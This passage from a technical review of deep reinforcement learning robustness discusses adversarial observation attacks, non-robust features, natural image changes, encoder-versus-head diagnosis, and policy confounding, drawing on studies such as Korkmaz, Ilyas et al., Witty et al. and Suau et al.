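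In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021) criticise earlier targeted attacks for similarly assuming that the attacked agent will perform about as well as the unattacked one. They instead trained a separate "deceptive policy" in the environment to find the paths with the lowest reward.

An agent's preferences can also be a poor guide to when it is vulnerable. In *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried the preference-based timing of Lin and colleagues on a driving agent in the racing simulator TORCS. This attack tended to strike on straight stretches, where the agent had a strong preference but a wrong action did little harm, and it had to attack about 80 steps. Another attack, which predicted where the car would end up, struck near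 a corner and needed one step. Behzadan and Hsu's adversary learns when to attack, so it avoids this mistake, but it still depends on the target's values to choose the action.

### A real observation attack with the same number of interventions

Because of these gaps, the design needs two more runs. One attacks the trained agent's observations, and the other forces actions on a near-optimal controller. All runs should allow the same number of interventions. The regret values below are invented.

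| Run, with five interventions | Regret |
|---|---|
| Trained agent, forced actions | 300 |
| Trained agent, altered observations | 90 |
| Near-optimal controller, forced actions | 180 |

In this example, an attacker who controls the actions does 210 points more damage than one who can only alter observations. The network resists most attempts to mislead it, and the forced-action test greatly overstates what a real attacker could do. If the first two regrets were equal, the network would offer no useful resistance. The 90 points come from a different attack, so they are not part of the 300.

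The observation attack needs a limit on the size of each alteration, since a large enough one can make almost any agent push the wrong way. Failed attempts should count towards the five interventions. The adversary should also train again for this run, because small alterations may not work at the moment when forcing an action does the most damage. It would also be useful to replay the original forced actions and record how many a real alteration can produce.

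In Behzadan and Hsu's reward rule, the cost c can depend on the state and the forced action, although they set it to 1 everywhere. An experimenter could instead set c to the size of the smallest change to the observation that would make the network choose that action. The adversary would then be penalized more for forcing actions that are hard to trick the network into taking, so the results would again depend on the network's sensitivity.

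Sun and colleagues came closest to doing this run. They trained an "antagonist" to decide when to attack and which action to induce, with a hard limit on the number of attacked steps, and then altered the observation to induce that action. Averaged over 20 random seeds, sharply reducing the reward took two attacked steps in a continuous-force version of the pole task, one in a hopping robot, three in a walking robot and five in a running one. They report that their alteration method succeeded on 100% of individual inputs. If that held in every state, forcing actions and altering observations would do equal damage. But they state no limit on the size of the alterations, and they didn't run the same antagonist with forced actions to check. *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019) shows that a tighter budget is possible by restricting the attacker to a few pixels in selected frames.

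Lin and colleagues split a second attack into the two steps this comparison needs. They first planned a sequence of actions as if they controlled the agent, then altered the images one at a time to make it follow the plan. In three of five games, the agent reached the chosen target more than 70% of the time when the target was fewer than 40 steps away. Not all the failures are evidence that the agent resisted the attack, because the plans relied on a model that predicts future video frames, and this model was less accurate in the two games with many random enemies. Forcing the planned actions directly would have shown how many of the plans would miss the target even if the agent followed them.

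The method of Qiaoben and colleagues also suits the comparison. After training the deceptive policy, they alter each observation by no more than a fixed amount to bring the victim's action probabilities as close as possible to those of the deceptive policy. An experimenter could measure how well the victim's network resists the attack by comparing the deceptive policy's return with that of the victim under attack. However, this version intervenes at every step, so a matched test with five interventions would need to limit the number of steps attacked.

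### A near-optimal controller under the same forced actions

In the table, the near-optimal controller loses 180 points to the task limit, and the trained agent loses another 120 to policy failure. If the two regrets were equal, retraining the head could not help. The near-optimal controller could be derived from CartPole's known physics or trained for a long time with forced actions included. It has to be tested against an adversary trained against it, because the pushes that defeated the original agent were timed to that agent's behavior and would be too easy a test.

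Based on the physics, this run should be informative with five forced actions. Suppose the pole is upright and still, and the adversary forces five pushes in a row to one side. A controller that then pushes back at every step stops the pole at about 9 degrees and can still bring it upright. After six forced pushes, the pole passes 12 degrees whatever the controller does. The same happens after five if the pole already leans just under 3 degrees in the direction of the fall, the most CartPole's starting states allow. So with five forced actions, even a perfect controller would lose some episodes, but it should survive many that a weaker one does not.

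The physics is the same for every agent, so the task limit can't exceed the smallest regret that any agent suffers against its best adversary. If A2C's regret against its best adversary is 224, at least 238 of the DQN agent's 462.5 lost points are due to policy failure (or representation failure in unfamiliar states). This rough estimate depends on the adversary used against A2C being close to the best possible, which nobody has checked.

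Schott and colleagues offer a scale for the task limit. They call an attack α-reward-preserving if an agent that adapts to it perfectly can still earn at least

worst + α · (normal − worst),

where "normal" is the best achievable return without an attack and "worst" is the best achievable return under the strongest allowed attack. If these are 500 and 100, an attack with α = 0.25 leaves at least 200 within reach. They apply the condition to every state and action, and use it to choose attacks that an agent can still learn from. In a diagnosis it could serve to exclude attacks like the nine forced pushes, which leave so little within reach that they can't tell a good policy from a bad one.

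### Later work

Few later studies have used the method. The 2020 survey *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* still listed a reusable measure of resilience and robustness as an unmet need, in almost the same words as Behzadan and Hsu. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work by Behzadan but not this test. No published follow-up appears to add either of the missing runs.

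Liu, Lee and Sarkar (2024), in *A study of natural robustness of deep reinforcement learning algorithms*, give some reason to expect that the observation attack would change the ranking of agents. They attacked both the observations and the actions of five common algorithms on five simulated robots, with six random seeds each. When they used the agents' own gradients to find damaging perturbations, DDPG and TD3 were the most sensitive to altered observations. SAC was the most sensitive to altered actions, and lost a large share of its reward even when the alterations were small. A forced-action test alone might have identified SAC as the fragile algorithm. Liu and colleagues limited the size of each perturbation, not the number of interventions, and a given size means something different for an observation than for a motor command. Subtracting one loss from the other therefore would not give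 the network's share.

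## Fragile features and the evidence for them

Forcing an agent's actions bypasses its perception, so this method can't show whether the agent's features are fragile. In the best-known account of fragile features, which comes from image classification, networks learn patterns that predict the right answer well in training but reverse under changes too small for a person to notice.

### Patterns that predict well and break easily

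Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose there are two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed change δ for each input:

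E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A *non-robust feature* is useful but not robustly useful. For example, a faint texture might average +0.5 in pictures of dogs and −0.5 in pictures of cats, which gives ρ = 0.5. If an invisible change to the picture can move the feature by 0.8, the worst-case average is −0.3, so the texture indicates the wrong animal on average.

To test whether real networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each training image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, until a trained classifier assigned it to a randomly chosen class. They then labelled the image with that class. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled, but a network trained on it still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% from guessing. In a second version, a fixed rule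 determined the new class from the old one, so the visible features were consistently paired with the wrong class. Accuracy was still 43.7%. The invisible alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help to classify ordinary images.

This could also explain transfer, where an attack computed for one network fools another, because two networks trained on similar data would learn many of the same non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images, and the designs that learned the most from them were also the ones that the original network's attacks fooled most often. They don't claim that all adversarial examples arise this way, and they cite attacks by Preetum Nakkiran that don't exploit such features.

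### Replacing labels with return

An agent has no list of correct actions to play the part of y. If a perturbation changes its action, the new action may be just as good. Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, therefore measures harm by the return R. A vector v is a *high-sensitivity direction* for a policy if, for some ε > 0, adding εv to every observation greatly reduces the expected return,

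E[R with s + εv] ≪ E[R with s],

while adding a random vector r of the same length hardly changes it:

E[R with s + εr] ≈ E[R with s].

The second condition excludes agents that fail under any noise of that size. The definition sets no threshold for a "great" reduction.

This carries over only half of the original idea, because it requires that a tiny change does damage but not that the pattern it disturbs was useful in training. In image classification, the relabelling experiment provided the evidence that such patterns were useful. A similar experiment for agents would alter each observation until a trained agent ranked a randomly chosen action highest, train a new network to choose those actions from the altered observations, and then let it play the unaltered game. If the new network scored well above chance, the alterations would contain patterns useful for playing. Korkmaz did not run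 such an experiment, so the case for non-robust features rests on how the directions behave.

### One direction across states, games and algorithms

Korkmaz trained agents on six Atari games with Double DQN, which corrects DQN's tendency to overestimate action values. In a given state, an attack method searches for the smallest change to the image that makes the agent prefer another action. Korkmaz then scaled this change to a fixed length at which random noise of the same length does little harm.

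The baseline computes a new direction for every state. The other three settings take a single direction from a random state of one episode and reuse it. The first adds it to every observation in another episode of the same game, the second to the observations of an agent playing a different game, and the third to the observations of an agent trained with another algorithm, in the same game or a different one.

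Korkmaz reports the damage as

impact = (clean score − perturbed score) / (clean score − worst score),

where the worst score comes from taking the worst action in every state. An impact of 0 means no loss and 1 means total collapse. Each figure averages 10 episodes. In the table, the first number in each pair is for an elastic-net attack, which changes fewer pixels, and the second is for the Carlini–Wagner attack, a standard method for finding minimal changes.

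| Game | New direction in every state | One direction, same game | One direction, other game | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.65 / 0.69 | 0.76 / 0.12 | 0.50 / 0.02 | 0.08 |
| RoadRunner | 0.82 / 0.88 | 0.96 / 0.65 | 0.82 / 0.92 | 0.03 |
| JamesBond | 0.10 / 0.04 | 0.61 / 0.02 | 0.91 / 0.30 | 0.04 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.75 / 0.65 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.04 | 0.05 |
| TimePilot | 0.82 / 0.33 | 0.52 / 0.23 | 0.31 / 0.02 | 0.03 |
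| Pong | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.95 / 0.97 | 0.05 |

With the elastic-net attack, a single direction taken from another game does far more damage than random noise in all six games. The Carlini–Wagner results are much less consistent, and in BankHeist, CrazyClimber and TimePilot the direction from another game does less damage than random noise. How far games share harmful directions therefore depends a lot on the method used to find them.

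Surprisingly, in JamesBond one fixed elastic-net direction does six times as much damage as a new one computed for every state. Korkmaz found that the fixed direction kept pushing the agent towards the same action, which stopped it from jumping far enough over obstacles. The directions computed for each state led to a variety of wrong actions, which did less harm. So the damage depends on the game's dynamics as well as on how easily the network's choice of action can be changed.

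Korkmaz also recorded which action the agent would have taken at each step of a perturbed episode if it had seen the true observation. In RoadRunner, JamesBond and TimePilot, the frequencies of these intended actions were close to those in clean episodes. In Pong, BankHeist and CrazyClimber, the frequencies changed considerably, which means the perturbation had led the agent into different states. Some of the loss in those three games may be policy failure, since the agent might have acted badly in those states even with a true observation.

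To compare algorithms, Korkmaz used SA-DDQN, a version of Double DQN that Zhang and colleagues designed to resist observation attacks. It adds a training penalty when a small change to the observation could make another action look better. Directions computed for ordinary agents still had an impact of 0.40 on SA-DDQN agents in RoadRunner, 0.76 in BankHeist and 1.00 in Pong. Directions from an ordinary agent in a different game had impacts of 0.55, 0.24 and 0.66 respectively, and random noise never exceeded 0.06. This is good evidence that agents trained with the penalty are still vulnerable to some of the attacks that work on ordinary agents. But the comparison covers only two closely related algorithms, which is too few to support the paper's conclusion that such features are independent of the training algorithm.

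### Sensitivity without a learned encoder

One of Korkmaz's own results shows that high-sensitivity directions don't require fragile learned features. Proposition 3.2 of the 2022 paper is about a policy with no encoder. Each action a has a weight vector wₐ, and the policy takes the action with the highest score ⟨wₐ, s⟩, the weighted sum of the numbers in the observation s. The proposition assumes that the weight vectors have similar lengths and don't overlap too much, that the best action leads the others by a moderate margin, and that some action b earns nothing in many of the states that matter. Under these assumptions, b's weight vector w_b is a high-sensitivity direction.

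Suppose the observation has 10,000 pixels, the weight vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and the best action scores 1 higher than action b. The attack adds 2w_b to the observation, which raises b's score by 2 and leaves the other scores unchanged, so b now leads by 1. If the change is spread evenly, each pixel moves by only 0.02, but the weights add up thousands of these small changes, all in b's favour. A random vector of length 2 also moves a typical pixel by 0.02, but it changes each score by only about 2/√10,000 = 0.02 because its effects mostly cancel.

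The same can happen in the last layer of a deep network, where the inputs are features instead of pixels. The head's weights may amplify a small feature error into a wrong action. Supplying clean features would restore the return, so the loss would count as representation failure even though the head did most of the amplifying. As with the rescaled networks discussed earlier, the size of the feature error isn't enough to determine whether the features or the head are at fault.

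Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function of the input, so the score ⟨w_b, s⟩ is itself a feature, and it may well be a non-robust one. Korkmaz could therefore be right that agents rely on non-robust features, but that wouldn't show anything about the encoder.

Korkmaz's main evidence for a link to features is that the perturbations often push the agent towards one particular action. In CrazyClimber, 71% of the changed actions became the same action, compared with 38% in BankHeist, 35% in JamesBond and 19% in TimePilot. In RoadRunner, 28% became one of the two actions that move the player directly left. An even spread over the game's 18 actions would have given about 11%. Korkmaz argues that such a shift suggests a feature that the agent uses to choose that action. But the direction w_b in the linear policy also pushes every state towards a single action, so the pattern fits both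 explanations.

### Rival explanations of transfer

Two agents might fail under the same perturbation because they learned the same fragile features, but they also have a lot in common before training.

The agents may share a network design. Korkmaz checked this in Pong by computing directions for one variant of Double DQN and applying them to four variants, including the original. The impact was 1.0 with directions from Pong, at least 0.97 with directions from another game, and below 0.08 with random noise. This control is narrow. The variants differ in whether they use prioritized replay, which changes how often the agent trains on each past experience, and a dueling network, which changes the layers after the convolutions, but neither changes the design of the convolutional encoder. Pong is also a poor choice for this test because nearly every attack there causes total collapse, which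 hides differences between designs.

The agents also receive images in the same format. Convolutional networks slide small filters across the image, and some patterns of edges or dots might disturb almost any such network. Random noise is a weak control for this possibility because it has no spatial structure. Two better controls, which Korkmaz does not report, would be an attack direction with its image patches shuffled and a direction computed for an untrained network of the same design. If either did as much damage as the original, learned features would not be needed to explain the transfer.

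The third shared element is the set of joystick actions. A constant bias towards almost any one action can ruin a game, whatever features produced the bias. In JamesBond, the direction taken from another game did more damage than the agent's own (0.91 against 0.61), which would be surprising if the damage came from disturbing features learned in JamesBond. To test whether action bias explains the damage, an experimenter could leave the observations unchanged and replace the agent's actions as often, and with the same substitutes, as the perturbation did. If the agent lost as much return, biasing the network's output would be enough to explain the transferred direction's effect, and the two games might have no fragile feature in common.

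The random-noise control shows that these agents share weaknesses well beyond a general sensitivity to noise. It is still unclear whether these weaknesses come from features learned in training.

### Where the sensitivity lies

Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, maps the parts of the image to which an agent is most sensitive. In each state, the method computes the gradient g, the direction in which a small change to the observation most quickly lowers the probability of the agent's preferred action. It then finds the unit vector G that best matches these gradients across all n visited states S, by maximizing

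(1/n)·Σ⟨G, gᵢ⟩².

Since G has one number per pixel, it can be displayed as an image.

To compare two sets of states, Korkmaz takes the vector G found in the second set and calculates how much of this sum it captures in the first, as a share of the maximum. A value of 1 means the vector captures as much as the first set's own vector, and 0 means the agent has no sensitivity along it in the first set. The table compares clean episodes with a second clean run and with two kinds of altered observation.

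| Game | Second clean run | Carlini–Wagner attack | Blurred images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| BankHeist | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| RoadRunner | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Pong | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

In Pong, the main direction captures only half as much sensitivity when it is taken from a second clean run of the same agent. Yet Pong is also the game where almost any transferred direction had an impact near 1 in the 2022 experiments. Evidently, a direction doesn't have to be the agent's most sensitive one to do severe damage, and there may be very many harmful directions.

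This may also resolve an apparent conflict between the two papers. The earlier one concluded that ordinary and adversarially trained agents share "the exact same high-sensitivity directions". The later one found that agents trained with SA-DDQN are sensitive in small, concentrated areas of the image that don't overlap with the areas where ordinary agents are sensitive. In RoadRunner and Freeway, the SA-DDQN agents' sensitivity also varied much more from one state to the next. Both sets of measurements can be correct if one perturbation harms both agents without being the most sensitive direction of either, but the earlier paper's claim that the directions are exactly the same would still be wrong.

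A sensitive area is not necessarily a fault. For the ordinary Pong agent, the map was brightest at the centre of the strip where its own paddle moves, and a good player has to respond to the paddle's position. The gradients also pass through the whole network, so the map shows where in the image the agent is sensitive, but not whether the sensitivity comes from the encoder or the head.

### Ordinary changes to the image

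Adversarial training protects agents against small worst-case changes to individual pixels. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) tested agents on changes that require no knowledge of the network: altered brightness and contrast, blur, compression artifacts, a slight rotation, a shift of one or two pixels, and a small change of perspective.

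These changes often harmed ordinary agents in five Atari games as much as a Carlini–Wagner attack did. In JamesBond, changing the brightness and contrast had an impact of 0.91, compared with 0.45 for the attack. The natural change was also far less noticeable. On a measure designed to match human perception, its distance from the original image was 0.011, compared with 0.262 for the attack.

Korkmaz then compared ordinary agents with agents trained by SA-DDQN and by RADIAL, another method meant to guarantee resistance to small perturbations. The main finding is that the ordinary agents were more robust to natural changes. The paper's table of results at fixed settings, which covers BankHeist and Pong, gives little support for this. Most of the impacts are above 0.95 for every agent, so the agents hardly differ. The clearest exception contradicts the finding, as blur in BankHeist had an impact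 of 0.98 on the ordinary agent and only 0.003 on the SA-DDQN agent.

The better evidence comes from a second experiment that varied the strength of each change. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness almost completely destroyed the adversarially trained agent's performance but barely affected the ordinary agent's. Korkmaz reports that adversarially trained agents were also less robust across a wide range of compression, rotation and contrast settings. So adversarial training can make an agent worse at handling some natural changes, though not all.

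Korkmaz explains the result in terms of spatial frequency. Adversarial attacks mostly add fine detail to the image, so training against them may leave agents exposed to changes in broad areas of light and dark. This explanation fits the brightness result, and an agent that ignores fine detail should also cope well with blur. The explanation fits the compression result less well, because compression also removes fine detail.

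Brightness is a useful case for diagnosis because adding the same amount to every pixel destroys almost no information unless some pixels reach pure black or white. A network could undo the change by subtracting that amount. When performance collapses, the information is therefore probably displaced rather than lost, and retraining either the encoder or the head might fix the problem if the features still distinguish the states that need different actions. Korkmaz tested only complete agents, so the experiments don't show which part adversarial training made worse.

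### Feature distance and visual distractors

Lyu and colleagues studied natural changes more directly in terms of features. Besides the feature term discussed earlier, their bound on lost return has two other main terms, one for different starting states and one for different dynamics. When the clean score comes from a limited number of training episodes, the bound also includes terms for sampling error, which shrink as the number of episodes grows.

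If every reward changes by at most L_r per unit change in the action, the feature term is

L_r·L₂·ϱ·(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ),

where L₂ is the head's Lipschitz constant, ϱ is the largest distance between an image's features with and without a distractor, and the episode has T + 1 steps. Lyu and colleagues give priority to ϱ because it is the only factor in the bound that a designer can control. That argument is about control, and the other terms can be far larger. Suppose ϱ = 0.1, the changed dynamics displace the state by 0.01 per step, and gaps between trajectories grow by up to 10% per step. With γ = 0.99, 101 steps and the remaining constants set to 1, the feature term is 6.4 and the dynamics term is about 6,200. It is also doubtful that ϱ is the only controllable factor, since training can make both the encoder and the head less sensitive, and their Lipschitz constants appear in the other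 terms.

The bound depends on the strong assumptions that the next state changes smoothly with the current state and action, and that the test dynamics differ from the training dynamics by at most a small fixed amount at each step. Lyu and colleagues show that the result still holds, with extra constants, when there are sudden jumps of limited size, but they accept that it fails if the jumps have no limit. They call such jumps emergencies and give the example of a robot dog falling over. This is a serious gap for diagnosis, because agents often lose most of their return in falls and crashes.

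Lyu and colleagues ran their experiments on the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, in which simulated robots learn from clean images and are then tested with changed colours or a video playing in the background. They compared six training methods on tasks such as making a two-legged figure walk. The methods included DrQ, which trains on randomly altered images but often fails in new settings, and PIE-G, which uses an image encoder already trained on photographs and is among the strongest. They expected the methods that generalize well to have smaller feature distances, and they report that the results agree with the theory.

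The compared methods differ in many ways, so the smaller feature distance may accompany good generalization without causing it. Feature distances from different networks also have different scales. Lyu and colleagues partly allow for this by also measuring how much the distractor changes the chosen action. This change has a common scale, but it depends on both the encoder and the head.

To check the assumption that the head is Lipschitz, they also sampled 10,000 pairs of states from ten episodes and plotted the difference in actions against the difference in features. The largest ratio of action difference to feature difference was finite, as it would be in any finite sample of pairs with distinct features. The plot gives a rough idea of the head's sensitivity in those states but can't rule out much sharper changes elsewhere.

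### What actor and critic encoders retain

A small distance between clean and altered features helps only if the features contain the information the agent needs. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) show that this information depends on the head. They studied methods such as PPO, which train an actor to choose actions and a critic to estimate future return. The actor and critic can share an encoder or use separate ones.

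One of their examples is an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The ideal actor needs just one piece of information, whether the current part is defective. The critic needs the number of parts left, because this determines how much reward is still to come. Features that are perfect for the critic may not reveal whether to accept the part.

Garcin and colleagues tested whether trained networks specialize in this way by estimating the mutual information between features and several other quantities. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The table shows how these estimates changed when PPO agents had separate encoders instead of a shared one. The agents played Procgen, a set of 16 games with computer-generated levels.

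| Information in the features about | Actor's encoder | Critic's encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| Future return | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken between two successive observations | +23% | −48% |
| Which observations follow one another | −96% | +324% |

In agents with separate encoders, the actor's encoder discarded nearly all the information about which observations follow one another. These agents still outperformed those with a shared encoder, including a shared network with four times as many parameters. An experimenter who found that an actor's features could not predict the next observation might conclude that the encoder was faulty, when it had only discarded information the actor didn't need.

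Retaining too much can be harmful. Garcin and colleagues prove that the gap between an agent's average return on its training levels and on all levels is at most

√(2D²·I/N),

where N is the number of training levels, I is the mutual information between the actor's features and the identity of the level, and no state's value exceeds D/2 in size. With values between −10 and 10, 200 levels and I = 1, the gap is at most 2. Reducing I by 20% lowers this limit to about 1.8. The bound applies to new levels of the same kind and doesn't cover corrupted images or changed physics.

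The 37% increase in the actor's information about future return is puzzling, because nothing trains a separate actor to predict return. Garcin and colleagues found that the share of available information extracted by the actor's encoder had hardly changed, but the observations themselves had become more informative. The critic influences which actions the actor learns to prefer, and it had led the agent to states whose observations contain more information about future return. A change in the information in features may therefore be due to a change in the states visited, so experimenters should also measure the information in the observations.

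The study also complicates the advice to fix a representation failure with a better encoder. Data augmentation for the actor improved scores on training and new levels with all three algorithms tested. But an objective called MICo, which arranges features according to differences in state value, generally made the actor perform worse. MICo pushes the actor's encoder toward keeping the kind of information the critic specializes in.

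When an agent's actor and critic have separate encoders, a diagnosis should examine the actor's, because the critic is not used to choose actions after training. It is less clear what to expect of the Atari agents in Korkmaz's experiments. They choose actions directly from value estimates, so the same encoder is used for both estimating values and choosing actions, and Garcin and colleagues did not study such algorithms.

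## Policies that fail in unfamiliar states or changed dynamics

A policy can fail even when its observations are accurate, because reinforcement learning agents collect their own training data and visit fewer kinds of state as they improve. A good CartPole agent keeps the pole nearly upright, so it rarely sees a pole that leans ten degrees and is falling. The network still produces an action for that state, but very little recent experience has shaped the choice. If something knocks the pole that far, the agent may respond poorly and reach an even less familiar state, and soon the pole is falling too fast for any push to bring it back upright.

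An experimenter can study unfamiliar states separately from changed dynamics by leaving the physics alone and choosing where the agent starts.

### Starting the agent in a chosen state

In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) did this with Amidar, an Atari game similar to Pac-Man. The player earns points the first time it crosses each line segment of a grid and dies if it touches any of five enemies. Witty and colleagues rebuilt the game so that they could set the position of every object, and trained value-based agents on its images. The game has no randomness and always starts the same way.

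They divide the game's valid states into three sets. *On-policy* states are those the agent reaches with more than some small probability when it follows its own policy from the normal start. *Off-policy* states are those that some other policy would reach but this agent normally doesn't. *Unreachable* states are valid under the game's rules, but no policy can reach them from the normal start.

Witty and colleagues placed agents in off-policy states in three ways. An agent took over from a human player partway through a game, took over from a differently trained agent, or played normally and then made 10 or 20 random moves. The takeovers and random moves came after 100 to 900 steps.

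To produce unreachable states, they edited the board before play began. They also trained a new agent for each kind of edit, which gives a rough idea of how well an agent can do under that edit.

| Edit before the game starts | Score of an agent trained for it, as a share of the normal score |
|---|---|
| Add one line segment | 94% |
| Start the player somewhere else | 90% |
| Fill in one to four line segments | 77% |
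| Move one enemy 1 to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
| Remove one to four enemies | 14% |

Filling in just one of the 88 segments could cut the original agent's score by an order of magnitude. The agent did worst with filled segments and new player positions, where it mostly stood still and often died without crossing a segment. A lower achievable score can't explain most of this loss, because agents trained for these two edits reached 77% and 90% of the normal score. The agent trained with enemies removed reached 14%, but this is a less useful estimate of the achievable score. Fewer enemies should make the game easier, so that agent probably trained badly.

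Starting an agent in a chosen state doesn't change the transition rule or the format of the images, so each joystick move has its usual effect and a competent agent could work its way back to states it knows. Witty and colleagues treat changes to the transition rule as a separate problem because after such a change an agent might never return to a situation where its training applies. This distinction depends on what counts as part of the state. Adding a line segment, for example, lets the player move where it previously couldn't, which is a change of state only if the state includes the layout of the board.

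The test also doesn't isolate the head. Witty and colleagues found that the states that hurt performance most produced activations in the last hidden layer that were furthest from those in training, so the features may have been poor even though the images were accurate. The agents also overestimated the value of off-policy and unreachable states, while their errors in normal play were small and roughly balanced. These overestimates could come from either the features or the head.

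Training on more varied experience helped the most. An agent that began every training game with 50 random moves scored almost twice as much as the original agent after human takeovers and after all five edits. Halving the size of the fully connected layers also helped, but less.

Witty and colleagues then froze the convolutional layers and retrained the fully connected ones on a version of the game where enemies moved differently. The agents originally trained with random openings had coped best with the edited boards, but they did not consistently do better after this retraining. Their advantage on the edited boards may therefore have come partly from the later layers, although changing how enemies move is also a different kind of test from editing the board.

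### Unfamiliar states with complete information

Agents that receive the full state instead of images can fail in the same way. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, tested a network that controls the two cooks in Overcooked, a game about making and serving onion soup. The network receives an exact description of the kitchen. Before the game, they placed up to three extra items in the kitchen, such as an onion on a counter or in a pot. All these arrangements could arise in normal play, so they are off-policy at most. The table gives average scores in one kitchen, Coordination Ring.

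| Training | Normal start | Random extra items | Items chosen to mislead the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 341.8 | 88.4 | 36.8 |
| Practice with varied partners | 365.6 | 234.7 | 121.3 |
| Self-play from varied starts | 311.7 | 240.2 | 221.1 |
| Varied partners, then Wang and Liu's method | 456.9 | 389.8 | 308.6 |

The self-play agent lost about three quarters of its score when a few items were placed at random. A lower achievable score can't explain the drop in this kitchen, because the best agent scored more with the extra items than the self-play agent scored without them. Other kitchens were harder. In one called Cross, random items cut the self-play agent's score from 399.5 to 36.1, and even the best agent reached only 333.8.

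Wang and Liu's method first uses supervised learning to train the agent to act in altered kitchens roughly as it would in the normal one, then continues with reinforcement learning. They added the supervised step because an agent that gets no reward in the altered kitchens has nothing to learn from. For the same reason, retraining a head by trial and error in a condition that hurts performance can fail even when the features are adequate.

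### Habits that make a cue predictive

Narrow experience can also change which observations the network relies on. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this *policy confounding* in *Bad Habits*. The agent's own behaviour creates a correlation between two things it observes, and the agent comes to rely on one as a substitute for the other. For example, in a maze with a fixed start and no randomness, an agent that always takes the same route could act on the clock alone, because the time reveals its position. If something delays the agent, the clock no longer indicates where it is.

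A simple example is Key2Door, a corridor with a key at one end and a door at the other. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) uses a version in which the agent observes its location, numbered 0 to 6, and whether it holds the key. The agent starts at location 2 and must go left to fetch the key, then right to the door. It earns 1 point for opening the door with the key and 0 for reaching the door without it, and each step carries a small penalty.

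Location 6 is next to the door. Suau calculated how often an agent there has the key, and the value of each move if it doesn't.

| Probability of taking the best action | Chance of holding the key at location 6 | Value of going left without the key | Value of going right without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (random) | 0.832 | 0.038 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.982 | 0.504 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.759 | 0 |

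As the agent improves, it almost always has the key when it reaches location 6. A network that always moves right from there, with or without the key, is correct on 999 of 1,000 visits, so training does almost nothing to keep the network sensitive to whether the agent has the key. If an experimenter then starts the agent at location 6 without the key, it walks to the door and earns nothing. Going back for the key would have been worth about 0.76.

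Suau and colleagues define confounding by comparing what the agent experiences with what would happen under an intervention. Let Φ(s) be the part of the state that the network uses, here the location. The policy π confounds this representation if, for some state and action,

R(Φ(s), a) under π ≠ R(do(Φ(s)), a),

or if the same mismatch appears in the probabilities of what comes next. The "do" means that the experimenter sets the location to 6 and considers every state with that location, including those the policy never visits. Under the agent's own policy, going right at location 6 nearly always earns 1. Under the intervention it earns 1 or 0, depending on the key.

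Suau and colleagues tested agents in three small grid worlds. In one, Diversion, the agent observes its column and row but always walks along the top row, so it can ignore its row coordinate until a sign forces it down to the bottom row. Agents trained with PPO, which learns only from data collected by its current policy, at first improved in both the normal and altered versions. Once they settled on one route, their scores fell in the altered versions but stayed high in the normal ones.

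DQN agents kept performing well in both versions, because DQN also trains on stored experience from earlier policies. In a maze where the agent must remember a coloured signal, DQN did well when it stored the last 100,000 experiences but got worse when it stored only the last 10,000. Continuing to take 10% of actions at random fixed the problem even with the smaller store. For PPO, replacing 20% of actions with random ones worked in this maze but not in Key2Door.

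### Why neither repair works alone

Policy confounding is hard to classify as either a representation failure or a policy failure, because the policy narrows the data, and training on the narrowed data leads the network to drop a variable that the agent needs elsewhere. For example, the encoder in Key2Door might drop the variable for whether the agent has the key, and the agent might then start at location 6 without the key.

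| Repair | What happens at location 6 |
|---|---|
| Add the key to the features, keep the head | The agent still goes right, because the head never learned to respond to the key |
| Keep the features, retrain the head | The head can't tell whether the agent has the key, so no single choice is right in both cases |
| Add the key and retrain the head | The agent can turn back without the key and open the door with it |

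In Key2Door, neither correcting the features nor retraining the head is enough alone. In the CartPole example where new lighting reversed the sign of the pole's angle, by contrast, either repair recovered the whole loss. Under the definitions used here, the entire loss in Key2Door counts as policy failure, because correct features don't help until the head is retrained. That label could mislead, because the encoder also has to change.

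The experiments also don't establish that the encoder drops the variable. Suau and colleagues changed only the coloured signal in the observation and found that the trained PPO policy's action probabilities changed little. But the encoder might still represent the signal even if the head no longer uses it, in which case retraining the head would be enough. In agents that receive a few numbers directly, whether the encoder keeps the signal also depends on which layers the experimenter counts as the encoder.

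Suau (2025) found that a detail of the training method affects how easily these habits form. Policy gradient methods adjust the probability of each sampled action in proportion to some measure of how well it turned out. One choice is the action's value Q. Another is the *advantage*, the action's value minus the average value V that the agent expects given its features:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(Φ(s)).

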